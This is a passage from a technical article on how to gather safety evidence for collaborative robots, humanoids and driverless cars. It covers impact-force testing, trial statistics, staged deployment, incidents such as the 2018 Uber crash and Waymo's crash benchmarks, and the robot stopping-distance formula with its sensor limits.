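The calculation is only a first estimate, because a robot's effective mass changes with its posture. Zanella and colleagues warn that using half the moving mass often overestimates the effective mass but can underestimate it in some positions, which would make the calculated speed unsafe. The 2025 standard requires measurements of force and pressure.

*Collaborative Robotics* (Falco, Marvel and Norcross, 2012) described an early measuring device that imitated how different body regions give under force. Current devices combine a spring, padding and a force sensor, often with a film that records pressure. To test a trapped hand, the engineer bolts the device to the table and lets the robot arm press on it. For a free impact, the device must be able to move back, as in a test protocol from COVR, a European robot-safety project. The engineer looks for the worst plausible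 contact, for example where the arm is fastest or the workpiece has a corner. The peak force must stay below the limit for brief contact, and the force that remains after half a second must stay below the limit for sustained contact.

The reading also depends on the device. At a given speed, the formula makes force proportional to √k, so a spring twice as stiff as the chest would give a reading 41% too high. DGUV (2022) therefore provides a method for converting readings. The mass of the device's moving part also affects the reading. In *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022), the device weighed 5.3 kilograms, while the specification assigns a hand a mass of 0.6 kilograms. By the formula, a 10-kilogram robot would hit the device about two and a half times as hard as it would hit a free hand. This error is on the safe side, but it could lead a factory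 to slow the robot more than necessary.

Hartmann and colleagues expect the measurements to raise engineering costs even for simple applications, and to slow the adoption of collaborative robots where collaboration isn't strictly necessary. They write that when a job needs more speed, a factory will often do better to keep people and robots apart.

### When the motions change from run to run

These measurements depend on the engineer knowing where the arm will go. A conventionally programmed arm repeats the same path thousands of times, so the engineer can find its most dangerous points. An arm with a learned controller may reach for the same workpiece differently each time, perhaps because the workpiece lies at another angle or a shadow has moved. Its elbow may then pass through a gap where no one took measurements.

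The most reliable solution is to test the robot at the limits of its permitted motion, which avoids having to test every path the arm might take. A conventional safety function caps the arm's speed and restricts the space it can enter, whatever the network commands. The engineer then measures contact at the highest permitted speed and in the worst postures within that space. If those results are acceptable, the arm's exact path matters much less. Speed limits do not stop the network from turning a sharp workpiece towards the worker or letting go of it, so these failures need separate trials.

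Suppose the engineer watches 300 handovers and the arm never drops a part. If the true chance of a drop is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If a robot completes N trials without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/N. After 300 handovers without a drop, the limit is about 1%, so a cell with 2,000 handovers a day could still drop 20 parts a day. To show a rate below one in 10 million, the engineer would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

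Robot trials are rarely independent, which weakens the result further. An engineer might try 30 arrangements of parts ten times each. If the ten repeats of each arrangement always have the same outcome, the test contains only 30 independent results, and the bound rises from 1% to 9.5%. Trials on one afternoon also share lamps, camera calibration and the person putting the parts back.

A team can also easily reach 300 consecutive successes by restarting the count after each failure. Software that fails once in 100 trials has about a 5% chance of completing 300 without a failure, so a team that keeps restarting without fixing anything should succeed after roughly 20 attempts. The team should report all those attempts. If it fixes something, it needs 300 new trials, because the earlier ones tested different software.

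Research on learned robot controllers has often reported success rates with few details. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues recommend that researchers describe the test conditions, measure more than success, analyse the results statistically and explain how the robot failed. Ordinary confidence figures are not valid if someone checks the score after each trial and stops when it looks good. In 2025, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues developed a method for comparing two controllers that lets engineers stop testing early without making false conclusions more likely.

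A factory should decide beforehand how many trials to run and what counts as a failure, then run them on different days with different parts, people and lighting. Someone who doesn't know which software version is running should score the trials. The factory also needs to count contacts, near misses and protective stops, as well as completed handovers.

### Introducing humanoids in stages

A cautious factory operator can introduce a humanoid robot behind a barrier, then in a restricted zone, and finally near people. Behind the barrier, a conventional gate switch protects people while engineers record how often the robot drops things, strays or loses its balance. In the restricted zone, trained staff may enter under set conditions, for example after the robot has stopped in a stable posture. Before the robot works near people, the operator needs evidence that it detects them reliably and that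 any contact, including from a fall, stays within acceptable limits.

ISO 10218 leaves the hazards of moving around to other standards, so the factory needs another basis for judging whether the robot walks safely. Part 2 of the standard also excludes any application that members of the public can reach.

Agility's Plexiglas cage belongs to the barrier stage, while other suppliers Mint interviewed are working on later stages. Fort Robotics combines the robot's own sensors with others mounted around the workspace, so the robot receives a person's position and pose. Nvidia has announced a system that interprets sensor data and stops the robot when conditions are unsafe. Mint's report gives no detection rates for either system, and without them a factory can't tell whether to remove the cage.

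Operators have mainly disclosed how much work their robots did. Agility announced in late 2025 that its humanoids had moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO. Figure, a Californian rival, reported that its robots had run for over 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina and loaded more than 90,000 parts. These totals show that the robots can do useful work for months, but not how often a person came near or a safeguard had to intervene. Even if no dangerous failure occurred in 1,250 hours, the 3/N rule would only put the rate below about one in 400 hours, whereas PL d requires less than one in a million hours.

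Impact measurements would be more informative. In November 2025, Figure's former head of product safety sued the company, alleging that it fired him after he warned that its robots could fracture a human skull. Figure said it fired him for poor performance. If the company published force measurements like those described above, outsiders could judge whether the robots are capable of causing such an injury.

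### What the injury records contain

The best American figures come from researchers searching general accident records for mentions of robots. In a 2023 study, Larry Layne of the occupational safety institute NIOSH found 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017. Fixed robots accounted for 83% of the deaths. In 78% of the deaths, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance.

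Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) searched the severe injury reports that employers filed with OSHA from 2015 to 2022 and found 77 robot accidents, which caused 93 injuries.

| | Fixed robots | Mobile robots |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 54 | 23 |
| Injuries | 66 | 27 |
| Typical injuries | Finger amputations, fractures of the head and torso | Fractures of the legs and feet |

These studies support the emphasis on maintenance and recovery in acceptance testing, but they cannot show how dangerous robots are per hour of work, because nobody recorded the hours. Searches also miss reports that call the robot "the machine". Employers must report a death, an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission to OSHA, so a broken wrist treated without admission may not appear in the severe injury data. Those data also largely exclude states that run their own safety programmes. Neither study can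 separate learned controllers from conventional ones, and most of the accidents happened before learned controllers were common in factories.

Regulators know more about driverless vehicles than about factory robots. A 2021 NHTSA standing order, amended in 2025, requires manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems, including some that only damage property. The reports identify the vehicle and describe the circumstances, and NHTSA publishes much of the data. Waymo also publishes the distance its vehicles drive without anyone at the wheel, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate. Outsiders could do the same for factory robots only if employers recorded and shared operating hours, software versions and unexpected contacts.

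## Testing driverless vehicles on public roads

Engineers can script how people behave around a driverless car on a test track, but not on a public road. Developers therefore release the car in stages, adding passengers, places or speed only when the previous stage has produced enough evidence of safety.

### From the test track to paid service

The order varies between companies, but a cautious developer might set these conditions.

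| Stage | What limits the harm | Evidence needed to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Closed track | Dummies take the place of pedestrians | The car passes the tests in its safety case, and the results match the simulator's |
| Public road with a safety driver | A trained person can take over | Few takeovers prevented a crash |
| Driverless, no passengers | Few cars, a small area, nobody on board | Enough miles without an injury; remote staff and emergency services can deal with a stranded car |
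| Paid service | The fleet grows slowly within the same area | Crash rates stay below those of human drivers on the same streets |
| New city or freeway | A small fleet, often with safety drivers again | Tests of whatever differs, such as weather, signals or speed |

Safety drivers prevent some crashes during testing, so the developer cannot rely on crash counts when deciding whether to remove them. Engineers replay each takeover in simulation to estimate what the car would have done alone. Suppose safety drivers take over 40 times in 100,000 miles, and the simulations suggest that two of those takeovers prevented a collision. Without the takeovers, the car would have about 20 collisions per million miles. Human drivers where Waymo operates have about six police-reported crashes per million miles (Waymo, 2025). Even if some of the 20 collisions were too minor for a police report, this car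 should keep its safety driver.

After that step, the evidence limits how fast the fleet should grow:

possible injury crashes = highest plausible rate × planned miles

By the 3/N rule used for robot trials, a million driverless miles without an injury put the rate below about three injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, the next million miles could still include about three such crashes, and the next ten million could include 30. A developer that doubles its mileage at each step will therefore discover a bad rate with fewer injuries than one that multiplies it by ten.

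California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, separates supervised rides from driverless ones and free rides from paid ones. It authorized Waymo to offer free supervised rides in July 2019, paid supervised rides in February 2022, free driverless rides in November 2022 and paid driverless rides in August 2023. Fares give a company a reason to keep its cars on the road when its engineers have doubts, although charging for a ride doesn't itself make it more dangerous.

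Evidence from one city or type of road applies only partly to another. In April 2026, a Waymo car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio at about 40 mph, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. Years of driving in dry Phoenix had provided little evidence about flooded streets. At a freeway speed of 65 mph, a car has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25 mph and needs to detect a stopped vehicle much further ahead.

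### What a safety driver can miss

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, with an operator behind the wheel, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the timeline.

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
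| 6 seconds | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 seconds | The software detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 1.2 seconds | The software determines that a collision is imminent but holds back from braking for one second |
| About 1 second | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 seconds | An alarm sounds and the car begins a plan to slow gradually |
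| 0.02 seconds | The operator starts to steer |
| Impact | The car is travelling at 39 mph |

The software kept changing its classification of the woman between vehicle, bicycle and other, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had also ruled out emergency braking when it could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, and relied on the operator to brake in those cases.

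At 45 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 60 metres to stop. The car covered roughly 100 metres after the software first detected the woman and before hitting her. It was dark, so the operator might not have seen her that early, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and criticised Uber for making it likely. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely reviewed video from the camera facing the remaining one. The operator had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the fleet about 50,000 times. People watch an automated system less closely when they seldom have to intervene, which the NTSB calls automation complacency. Supervision may therefore be weakest just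 as the software becomes good enough for the developer to consider removing the supervisor.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse, but it did not need the operator to be watching the road. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, made Volvo's braking available again and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

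On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin involving cars operated by Avride, an American robotaxi company. One crash allegedly caused a minor injury. An operator was in the driver's seat every time. Videos show the cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for traffic and hitting objects that partly blocked the lane. Avride had been carrying members of the public in Dallas through Uber's app since December 2025.

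Only one of the crash reports mentions the operator trying to intervene, according to KERA News' *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (2026). The reports do not show how often Avride's operators fail, because they leave out takeovers that prevented a crash. Avride replied in a statement that most of the cars were travelling slowly and that other road users' actions led to many of the crashes (Carrier Management, 2026). Those actions may explain many of the crashes, but they do not explain why a car would hit a stationary object.

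In August, Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles. Avride acknowledged in its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), that the car could swerve or merge with too little warning for the operator to prevent a collision. If a car moves sideways at one metre per second towards a vehicle one metre away, even an attentive operator has only a second to notice, decide and steer. Avride has restricted the car's sideways manoeuvres and is adding a collision warning for the operator. The restrictions are likely to matter more, since a warning only helps if it comes early enough.

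Private owners also supervise driving software, usually without a test driver's training. NHTSA is investigating 58 incidents in which Teslas using the company's supervised driving software broke traffic laws, such as by running red lights or driving against traffic. Fourteen of the incidents were crashes, with 23 injuries in total. About 2.9 million cars have the software, but nobody can calculate an incident rate without knowing how many miles they have driven with it. The incidents do show that a legally responsible driver does not always stop a car from running a red light.

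### How Tesla and Zoox removed their supervisors

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, who could stop the car but had no steering wheel. In January 2026, it began running a few cars there without an employee on board, while others still carried one.

Amazon's Zoox tested its software in converted Toyota SUVs with safety drivers at the wheel. Its own robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, so a safety driver could not supervise it in the same way. Zoox carried its employees in the robotaxi on public roads in California in 2023, and opened free rides to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025.

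Tesla's approach makes the supervised miles easier to use as evidence. If the car and software stay the same, removing the employee changes only who can intervene, and Tesla can put the employee back if something goes wrong. Zoox changed the vehicle as well as the supervision. The robotaxi's cameras sit in different places from those on the Toyotas, and its brakes and steering respond differently, so Zoox's engineers need matched tests to show that results from the Toyotas also hold for the robotaxi. But Zoox had to design the robotaxi from the start to cope without a driver.

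In both cases, the most useful figures would be how often the supervisors intervened in the final months and how many of those interventions prevented a crash. The number of rides completed with an employee on board is not a substitute, because the employee may have been the reason a ride ended safely.

### Why miles are slow proof

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety by mileage alone. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/N rule, with N counted in miles, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take twelve and a half years to drive that far. If one death occurs, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.74 and the distance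 rises to 435 million miles. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles, the distance over which about 96 deaths would occur at the human rate.

Less serious harm is more common, so evidence about it accumulates faster. The first two rates below are Waymo's estimates for human drivers in the areas where it operates.

| Outcome | Human rate | Miles without one needed to match it |
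|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million |
| Death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that no developer could prove the reliability of its cars in this way before releasing them. They were right about deaths, because by the time a fleet has driven the 275 million miles needed, it is already carrying passengers. But a developer can collect enough supervised or empty-car miles before then to learn something about minor injuries.

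### What American crash reports contain

Until June 2025, NHTSA's Standing General Order required companies to report every crash with any property damage. Under the order's third amendment, they must still report crashes that cause injuries, but they must report a crash with property damage alone only when the damage exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle struck something.

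The change reduces paperwork for trivial bumps, but Waymo says its minor crashes can no longer be compared with human drivers' crashes because no human crash database uses the same mix of thresholds. The company has therefore stopped publishing that comparison. Crashes with injuries or deployed airbags can still be compared.

The order requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven. NHTSA reported 118 crashes involving automated driving systems in January 2026, 88 in February and 31 in March, according to the Dallas Observer. The drop could be due to safer cars, fewer miles driven or late reports. Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of the federal crash reports it counts, so outsiders can check its crash totals.

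### Waymo's record through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The overall counts below are calculated from the company's published percentages and number of crashes avoided.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
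| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury crash between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury crash, front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

These figures count every crash in which a Waymo car made contact with something, regardless of fault. Front-to-rear collisions account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The category does not show which vehicle hit the other, but a careful robotaxi can do less to avoid being hit from behind than to avoid a crash when it turns across a junction.

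Three serious crashes are few, so chance could have made the result look better or worse than Waymo's true rate. Engineers can find the limits by asking two questions. How low could the true average be and still give three or more crashes 2.5% of the time? How high could it be and still give three or fewer 2.5% of the time? The answers are 0.62 and 8.77. Dividing by the expected 58 gives the range:

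0.62/58 ≈ 1% and 8.77/58 ≈ 15%

Waymo therefore has between 85% and 99% fewer serious crashes than the benchmark. Waymo announced 20 times fewer, but the same calculation gives a range of about 7 to 94 times fewer. If the benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the reduction would still be at least 70%.

The count of three serious crashes may also rise, because Waymo uses police reports to decide whether an injury was serious and marks a crash as unknown if it can't get the report before publication. If five more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall to 86%. The evidence for individual cities is weaker. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two serious crashes over the same distance, and a fleet no safer than they are would have a 15% chance of having none.

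An earlier count in Waymo's *From the road* (2026) found 92% fewer serious crashes over 170 million miles. The rise to 95% is too small to show that the cars improved.

The peer-reviewed version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles to January 2025. It found statistically significant reductions in crashes involving injury, serious injury or airbag deployment. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% less frequent than the human benchmark (range 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types showed a significant increase, though a moderate increase could go undetected in types with few crashes. eWeek put the reduction in suspected serious injuries at 85%.

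### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

To calculate a crash rate for human drivers, Waymo divides the number of passenger vehicles in police-recorded crashes by the miles people drove in such vehicles, using data from the counties where it operates. Counting crashed vehicles rather than crashes is correct because a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles whose miles both appear in the total. The national rate is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles, so comparing Waymo's cars with the first figure makes human drivers look much safer than they are.

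The benchmark also needs to include crashes that are not reported to police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the recorded number by 0.68. It applies this correction only to the figure for all injuries, not to the figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments. The estimate is national, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities.

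The next adjustment accounts for location. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If residents do a quarter of their driving downtown, their average is three. A robotaxi that does three-quarters of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of five. Waymo makes this adjustment using map cells of about half a square mile. It reports that its benchmarks rose by 18% to 29% when it introduced the method in 2024.

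Both adjustments are reasonable, but both favour Waymo. Without the under-reporting correction, the human injury rate falls from 3.77 to 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers falls from 82% to 74%. Removing the 29% location adjustment as well lowers the reduction to about 66%. Even without either adjustment, Waymo therefore has a lower injury-crash rate than human drivers, though the difference is smaller.

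Time of day, by contrast, probably makes the main benchmark understate the risk on the trips Waymo drives. The benchmark ignores time of day because public mileage figures are annual averages. According to a Waymo article republished by Awan (2026) in *Waymo research*, human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. are two to five times the average on weekdays and up to six times at weekends. Waymo's cars do about four times as large a share of their driving overnight as the average human does. A separate study matched the hour and day over 127 million miles and found 359 fewer injury crashes than expected, with 53% of the reduction between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

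The benchmark excludes freeways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Waymo describes its freeway mileage as limited but does not specify whether the 271.3 million miles include it. If they do, the comparison overstates Waymo's safety advantage. If a tenth of the miles were on freeways and every crash happened on other streets, the benchmark for human drivers would drop from 58 serious crashes to 52, and Waymo's reductions would fall from 95% to 94% for serious crashes and from 82% to 80% for injuries. Waymo should publish the split, but freeway miles cannot explain reductions this large.

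### What can be said about deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. Its 271.3 million miles are close to the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but the 275 million figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a junction in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. A count that ignores fault must include this crash, even though the Waymo did nothing to cause it.

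With one death over 271.3 million miles, the highest plausible rate would be 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, above the human average of 1.09, and any further deaths would raise it. Human drivers would be expected to have about three deaths over that distance, but a fleet exactly as dangerous would have one or none about 20% of the time.

The national average is also the wrong comparison for city streets. Awan reports that human drivers are involved in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often on surface streets in Memphis as on surface streets in Boston, and that across the 50 largest urban areas the rate is 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways.

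It is reasonable to infer from injury data that Waymo will reduce deaths, because fatal crashes usually resemble other serious ones and its cars don't speed or have drunk drivers. However, the software could have a fault that seldom causes a crash but kills someone when it does, and 271 million miles may not be enough to find it.

### Objections to Waymo's figures

Waymo employees wrote the 56.7-million-mile study, and critics want more independent evaluations, according to Quartz. Waymo replies that the law requires it to report crashes, that the study passed peer review and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. Two readers, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, contacted the company in 2024 and prompted it to revise its analysis. Among other changes, Waymo began to include injuries of unknown severity, which added four earlier crashes to its own count.

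Outsiders still rely on Waymo for mileage data. Insurance claims provide a partial check on the company's crash reports because they come from people seeking compensation. Over 25 million miles, the insurer Swiss Re found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims against Waymo than against human drivers. But Swiss Re worked with Waymo on the study, so it is not an independent reanalysis. An independent reanalysis would require a regulator to verify both the miles and the crashes.

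Another objection is that the average driver is a low standard. Waymo argues that the average shows how its cars change safety on today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Both points are fair, but neither shows that the cars meet a higher standard. The Swiss Re study also compared Waymo with newer human-driven cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, and found reductions almost as large, at 86% and 90%. This comparison accounts for the age of the cars but doesn't exclude drunk drivers. To match Waymo's injury rate, careful drivers would need to have 82% fewer injury crashes than the average. They might come closer to that rate than the average driver does, especially at night, but the gap is large.

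Driverless cars have no driver and often carry no passengers, so their crashes can injure fewer people even if the cars drive no better than humans. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. Empty seats are also an unlikely explanation for the reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians.

The objection about changing software is harder to answer because the total combines many releases, although more than a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026. Waymo replies that researchers often group versions of a safety technology, and that it tests each release separately before deployment. Grouping is acceptable for measuring the fleet's overall effect, but it cannot show that the current release is safe, so new releases still need their own tests. Over 4 million miles, roughly a week's driving,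 Waymo would expect about three injury crashes. If a new release doubled the rate, Waymo would expect five or six, but would still see three or fewer about one week in five.

Crash statistics also miss dangerous driving that doesn't end in a collision. When NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo in 2024, it learned from public reports, not from the company's crash reports, that cars had driven towards oncoming traffic and entered construction zones. Crash statistics would also miss a car passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Waymo's comparison leaves out some collisions too, because it counts only those involving contact with the Waymo car. If a robotaxi stops in a traffic lane and two other vehicles crash while avoiding it, the comparison doesn't include that crash.

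Waymo replies that its cars must be able to handle difficult situations, or its crash rates would be higher. Crash rates are good evidence about situations that often lead to crashes, but not about other failures, such as blocking an ambulance, which a Waymo car did near a mass shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026. Austin's public dashboard of incidents involving automated vehicles listed 31 for 2026 by the middle of May, according to the Dallas Observer. The city of Dallas did not provide its residents with a similar list.

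## Keeping a robot at a safe distance from people

Power and force limiting, described earlier, lets a robot touch people gently, but it usually requires the robot to move slowly. A heavy arm that needs to work fast must stop before anyone can reach it. Speed and separation monitoring does this by slowing or stopping the robot as people approach. The safe distance is simple to calculate, but the method only works if the sensors detect the person every time.

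### The monitoring loop

The controller repeats the same steps many times a second.

1. Sensors look for people and measure the gap between each person and the nearest moving part of the robot.
2. The controller calculates how large the gap must be for the robot to stop in time.
3. If the actual gap is comfortably larger, the robot runs at full speed. As the gap shrinks, the robot slows down, which also reduces the gap it needs.
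4. If the actual gap falls below the required one, the robot stops.
5. The robot restarts only under set conditions.

Many factories use a simpler version with fixed zones. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes one in which the robot runs at full speed while people are in the green zone, slows when someone enters the yellow zone and stops when they enter the red one.

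The conditions for restarting a robot depend on what its sensor can detect. If the sensor tracks people continuously, the robot can resume once they have moved far enough away, as *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* explains. A light curtain detects only that someone has crossed the beams. That person may still be inside, so someone has to check the cell and press reset from outside. The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023) allows a machine in automatic mode to restart by itself only if this creates no hazard. A zone can look empty when a worker is kneeling behind a pallet, so automatic restart requires sensors that cover the whole zone.

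NIST, the American standards institute, built a test system that calculated distance, closing speed and time to contact. NIST collected performance data with a separate measurement system, which is good practice because a sensor's errors in measuring distance can't be detected from its own readings alone.

### How large the gap must be

According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-2 listed speed and separation monitoring without explaining how to implement it. The 2025 edition gives a formula in a binding annex. A common simplified form is:

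S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z

S is the smallest gap allowed between the person and the robot. Suppose a person walks towards an arm that is moving towards them at 1 metre per second.

| Term | Meaning | Example | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| v_h(T_r + T_s) | How far the person walks at speed v_h during the reaction time T_r and the stopping time T_s | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.3 s) | 0.64 m |
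| v_r T_r | How far the robot moves at speed v_r before it starts to brake | 1.0 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | Measured | 0.15 m |
| C | Intrusion distance: how far part of the body can reach into the zone before the sensor detects it | Depends on the sensor | 0.20 m |
| Z | Uncertainty about the positions of the person and the robot | Depends on both | 0.06 m |
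| S | Required gap | | 1.15 m |

More than half of the gap comes from the person's movement. The reaction time, T_r, includes everything that happens before braking starts. In *A Multisensory Edge-Cloud Platform for Opportunistic Radio Sensing in Cobot Environments* (2021), for instance, it includes collecting sensor data and processing them on a nearby computer or in the cloud. If a neural network adds 0.3 seconds of processing, T_r rises from 0.1 to 0.4 seconds and the required gap from 1.15 to 1.93 metres. Each extra tenth of a second adds 26 centimetres because the person and the robot both keep moving. The floor area within that distance of a single point grows from about 4 to nearly 12 square metres, which is more space than many factories have to spare.

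*Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) notes that the walking speed of 1.6 metres per second comes from ISO 13855. In the first example, the gap would have to be 1.71 metres for a worker running at 3 metres per second, so the assessor has to consider whether anyone might run there.

Published examples also need checking. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a gap of only 0.236 metres for a commercial arm moving at 5 metres per second, before adding the intrusion distance and the uncertainty about the person's position. The calculation assumes that the arm stops in 0.1 seconds and travels 0.05 metres while stopping. An arm that slowed steadily from 5 metres per second to a stop in 0.1 seconds would travel 0.25 metres, which raises the gap to 0.436 metres. *Safe physical HRI* used a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping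 time of 0.43 seconds for its robot, so the person's movement alone required a gap of 0.85 metres.

Engineers can reduce the required gap by calculating it from the robot's actual movement instead of its worst case. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), the system surrounds each link of the arm with a virtual sphere that grows with the arm's speed, and it recalculates the radius every 0.1 seconds. Other methods calculate everywhere the person and the robot could be by the time the robot stops. *A General Safety Framework* reports that these methods let a robot keep working with someone about 0.2 metres away if sensors continuously measure the person's pose.

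*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) presents a method that predicts the smallest distance between a person and a robot up to the moment the robot stops. The paper warns against relying on the current distance alone, because the two may come much closer during braking. The method checks the distance at moments including the start, the end of the reaction time and the full stop.

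### Measuring how long the robot takes to stop

Doosan Robotics' *Measurement Methods and Conditions* defines the stopping time as the time from the stop signal until the whole arm is still. The sensor's delay comes before that signal, so the engineer has to include it in T_r. Doosan measures the base, shoulder and elbow joints, which move the arm furthest. It tests the shoulder and elbow while the arm moves downwards, when gravity works against the brakes.

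Manufacturers typically publish stopping figures for 33%, 66% and 100% of the maximum speed, load and extension, so buyers can look up conditions similar to their own. But the figures don't cover every application. The *Product specification* for ABB's CRB 1300 warns that stopping may take longer when more than one joint is moving, and its figures assume the rated load with nothing else mounted on the arm. *Robot stopping distances according to ISO 10218-1*, a page from a robot manual, says that when the robot cuts its power at once and relies on its brakes (stop category 0), the distance varies with the individual brakes and the friction in the joints.

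A heavier load has more momentum, so the same brakes take longer to stop it. Worn brakes also take longer, even with the original load. Suppose either change raises the stopping time from 0.3 to 0.4 seconds and the braking distance from 0.15 to 0.20 metres. The required gap is then 1.36 metres, and a cell still set to 1.15 metres is 21 centimetres short. The factory should therefore repeat the measurement regularly and after fitting a heavier gripper. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers, where appropriate, to enable users to test the safety functions themselves.

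### What each sensor misses

Sensor makers often state reliability as a safety integrity level (SIL), a scale from the general standard IEC 61508. SIL 2 covers the same range of dangerous failures per hour as PL d, and SIL 1 allows ten times as many. The delays below are rough typical values.

| Sensor | What it can miss | Delay | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light curtain | A person who is already past the beams or reaches around them | 0.01–0.03 s | Up to PL e |
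| Laser scanner | An arm reaching over the plane it scans | About 0.1 s | Usually PL d |
| Radar | A person standing very still or behind metal | About 0.1 s | SIL 2 for some modules |
| 3D camera | A person hidden behind a pallet, or dark clothing that reflects little light | 0.1–0.3 s | PL c for one recent camera |
| Learned person detector | A person who looks unlike those in its training pictures | 0.1 s or more, depending on the computer | SIL 1 for one camera |

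An ordinary safety laser scanner detects only what crosses a single flat plane, as All About Industries' *Certified 3D ultrasound sensor for safe person detection* points out. A scanner at shin height detects a worker's legs but not the head of someone leaning over a conveyor. Engineers account for this with a larger intrusion distance C.

Several newer sensors monitor a volume instead of a plane. According to Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety*, the German manufacturer SICK has a camera certified to PL c that measures distance by timing reflected light. Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* (2026) describes a system that uses the same principle to slow and stop an existing industrial robot. On 30 June 2026, the Norwegian company Sonair announced SIL 2 and PL d certification for an ultrasonic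 sensor. New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety* overstates the achievement in its title, because Sensory Robotics had announced its certified 3D system almost three weeks earlier. All About Industries more narrowly calls Sonair's device the first certified 3D ultrasonic sensor.

A certificate also applies only under certain conditions. Fog, rain and snow can make a scanner miss people or stop for no reason. TÜV Rheinland's *First-ever Certification of a Safety Laser Scanner for Outdoor Use* reports that SICK therefore had a scanner certified for outdoor use. The certificate is based on IEC 62998, which includes tests for such conditions. BSI's *Safety of machinery* notes that sensors in public places may also need to detect wheelchairs, walking sticks and infusion stands. A scanner tested with a cylinder the width of a leg might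 not detect a walking stick.

### From missed frames to dangerous misses

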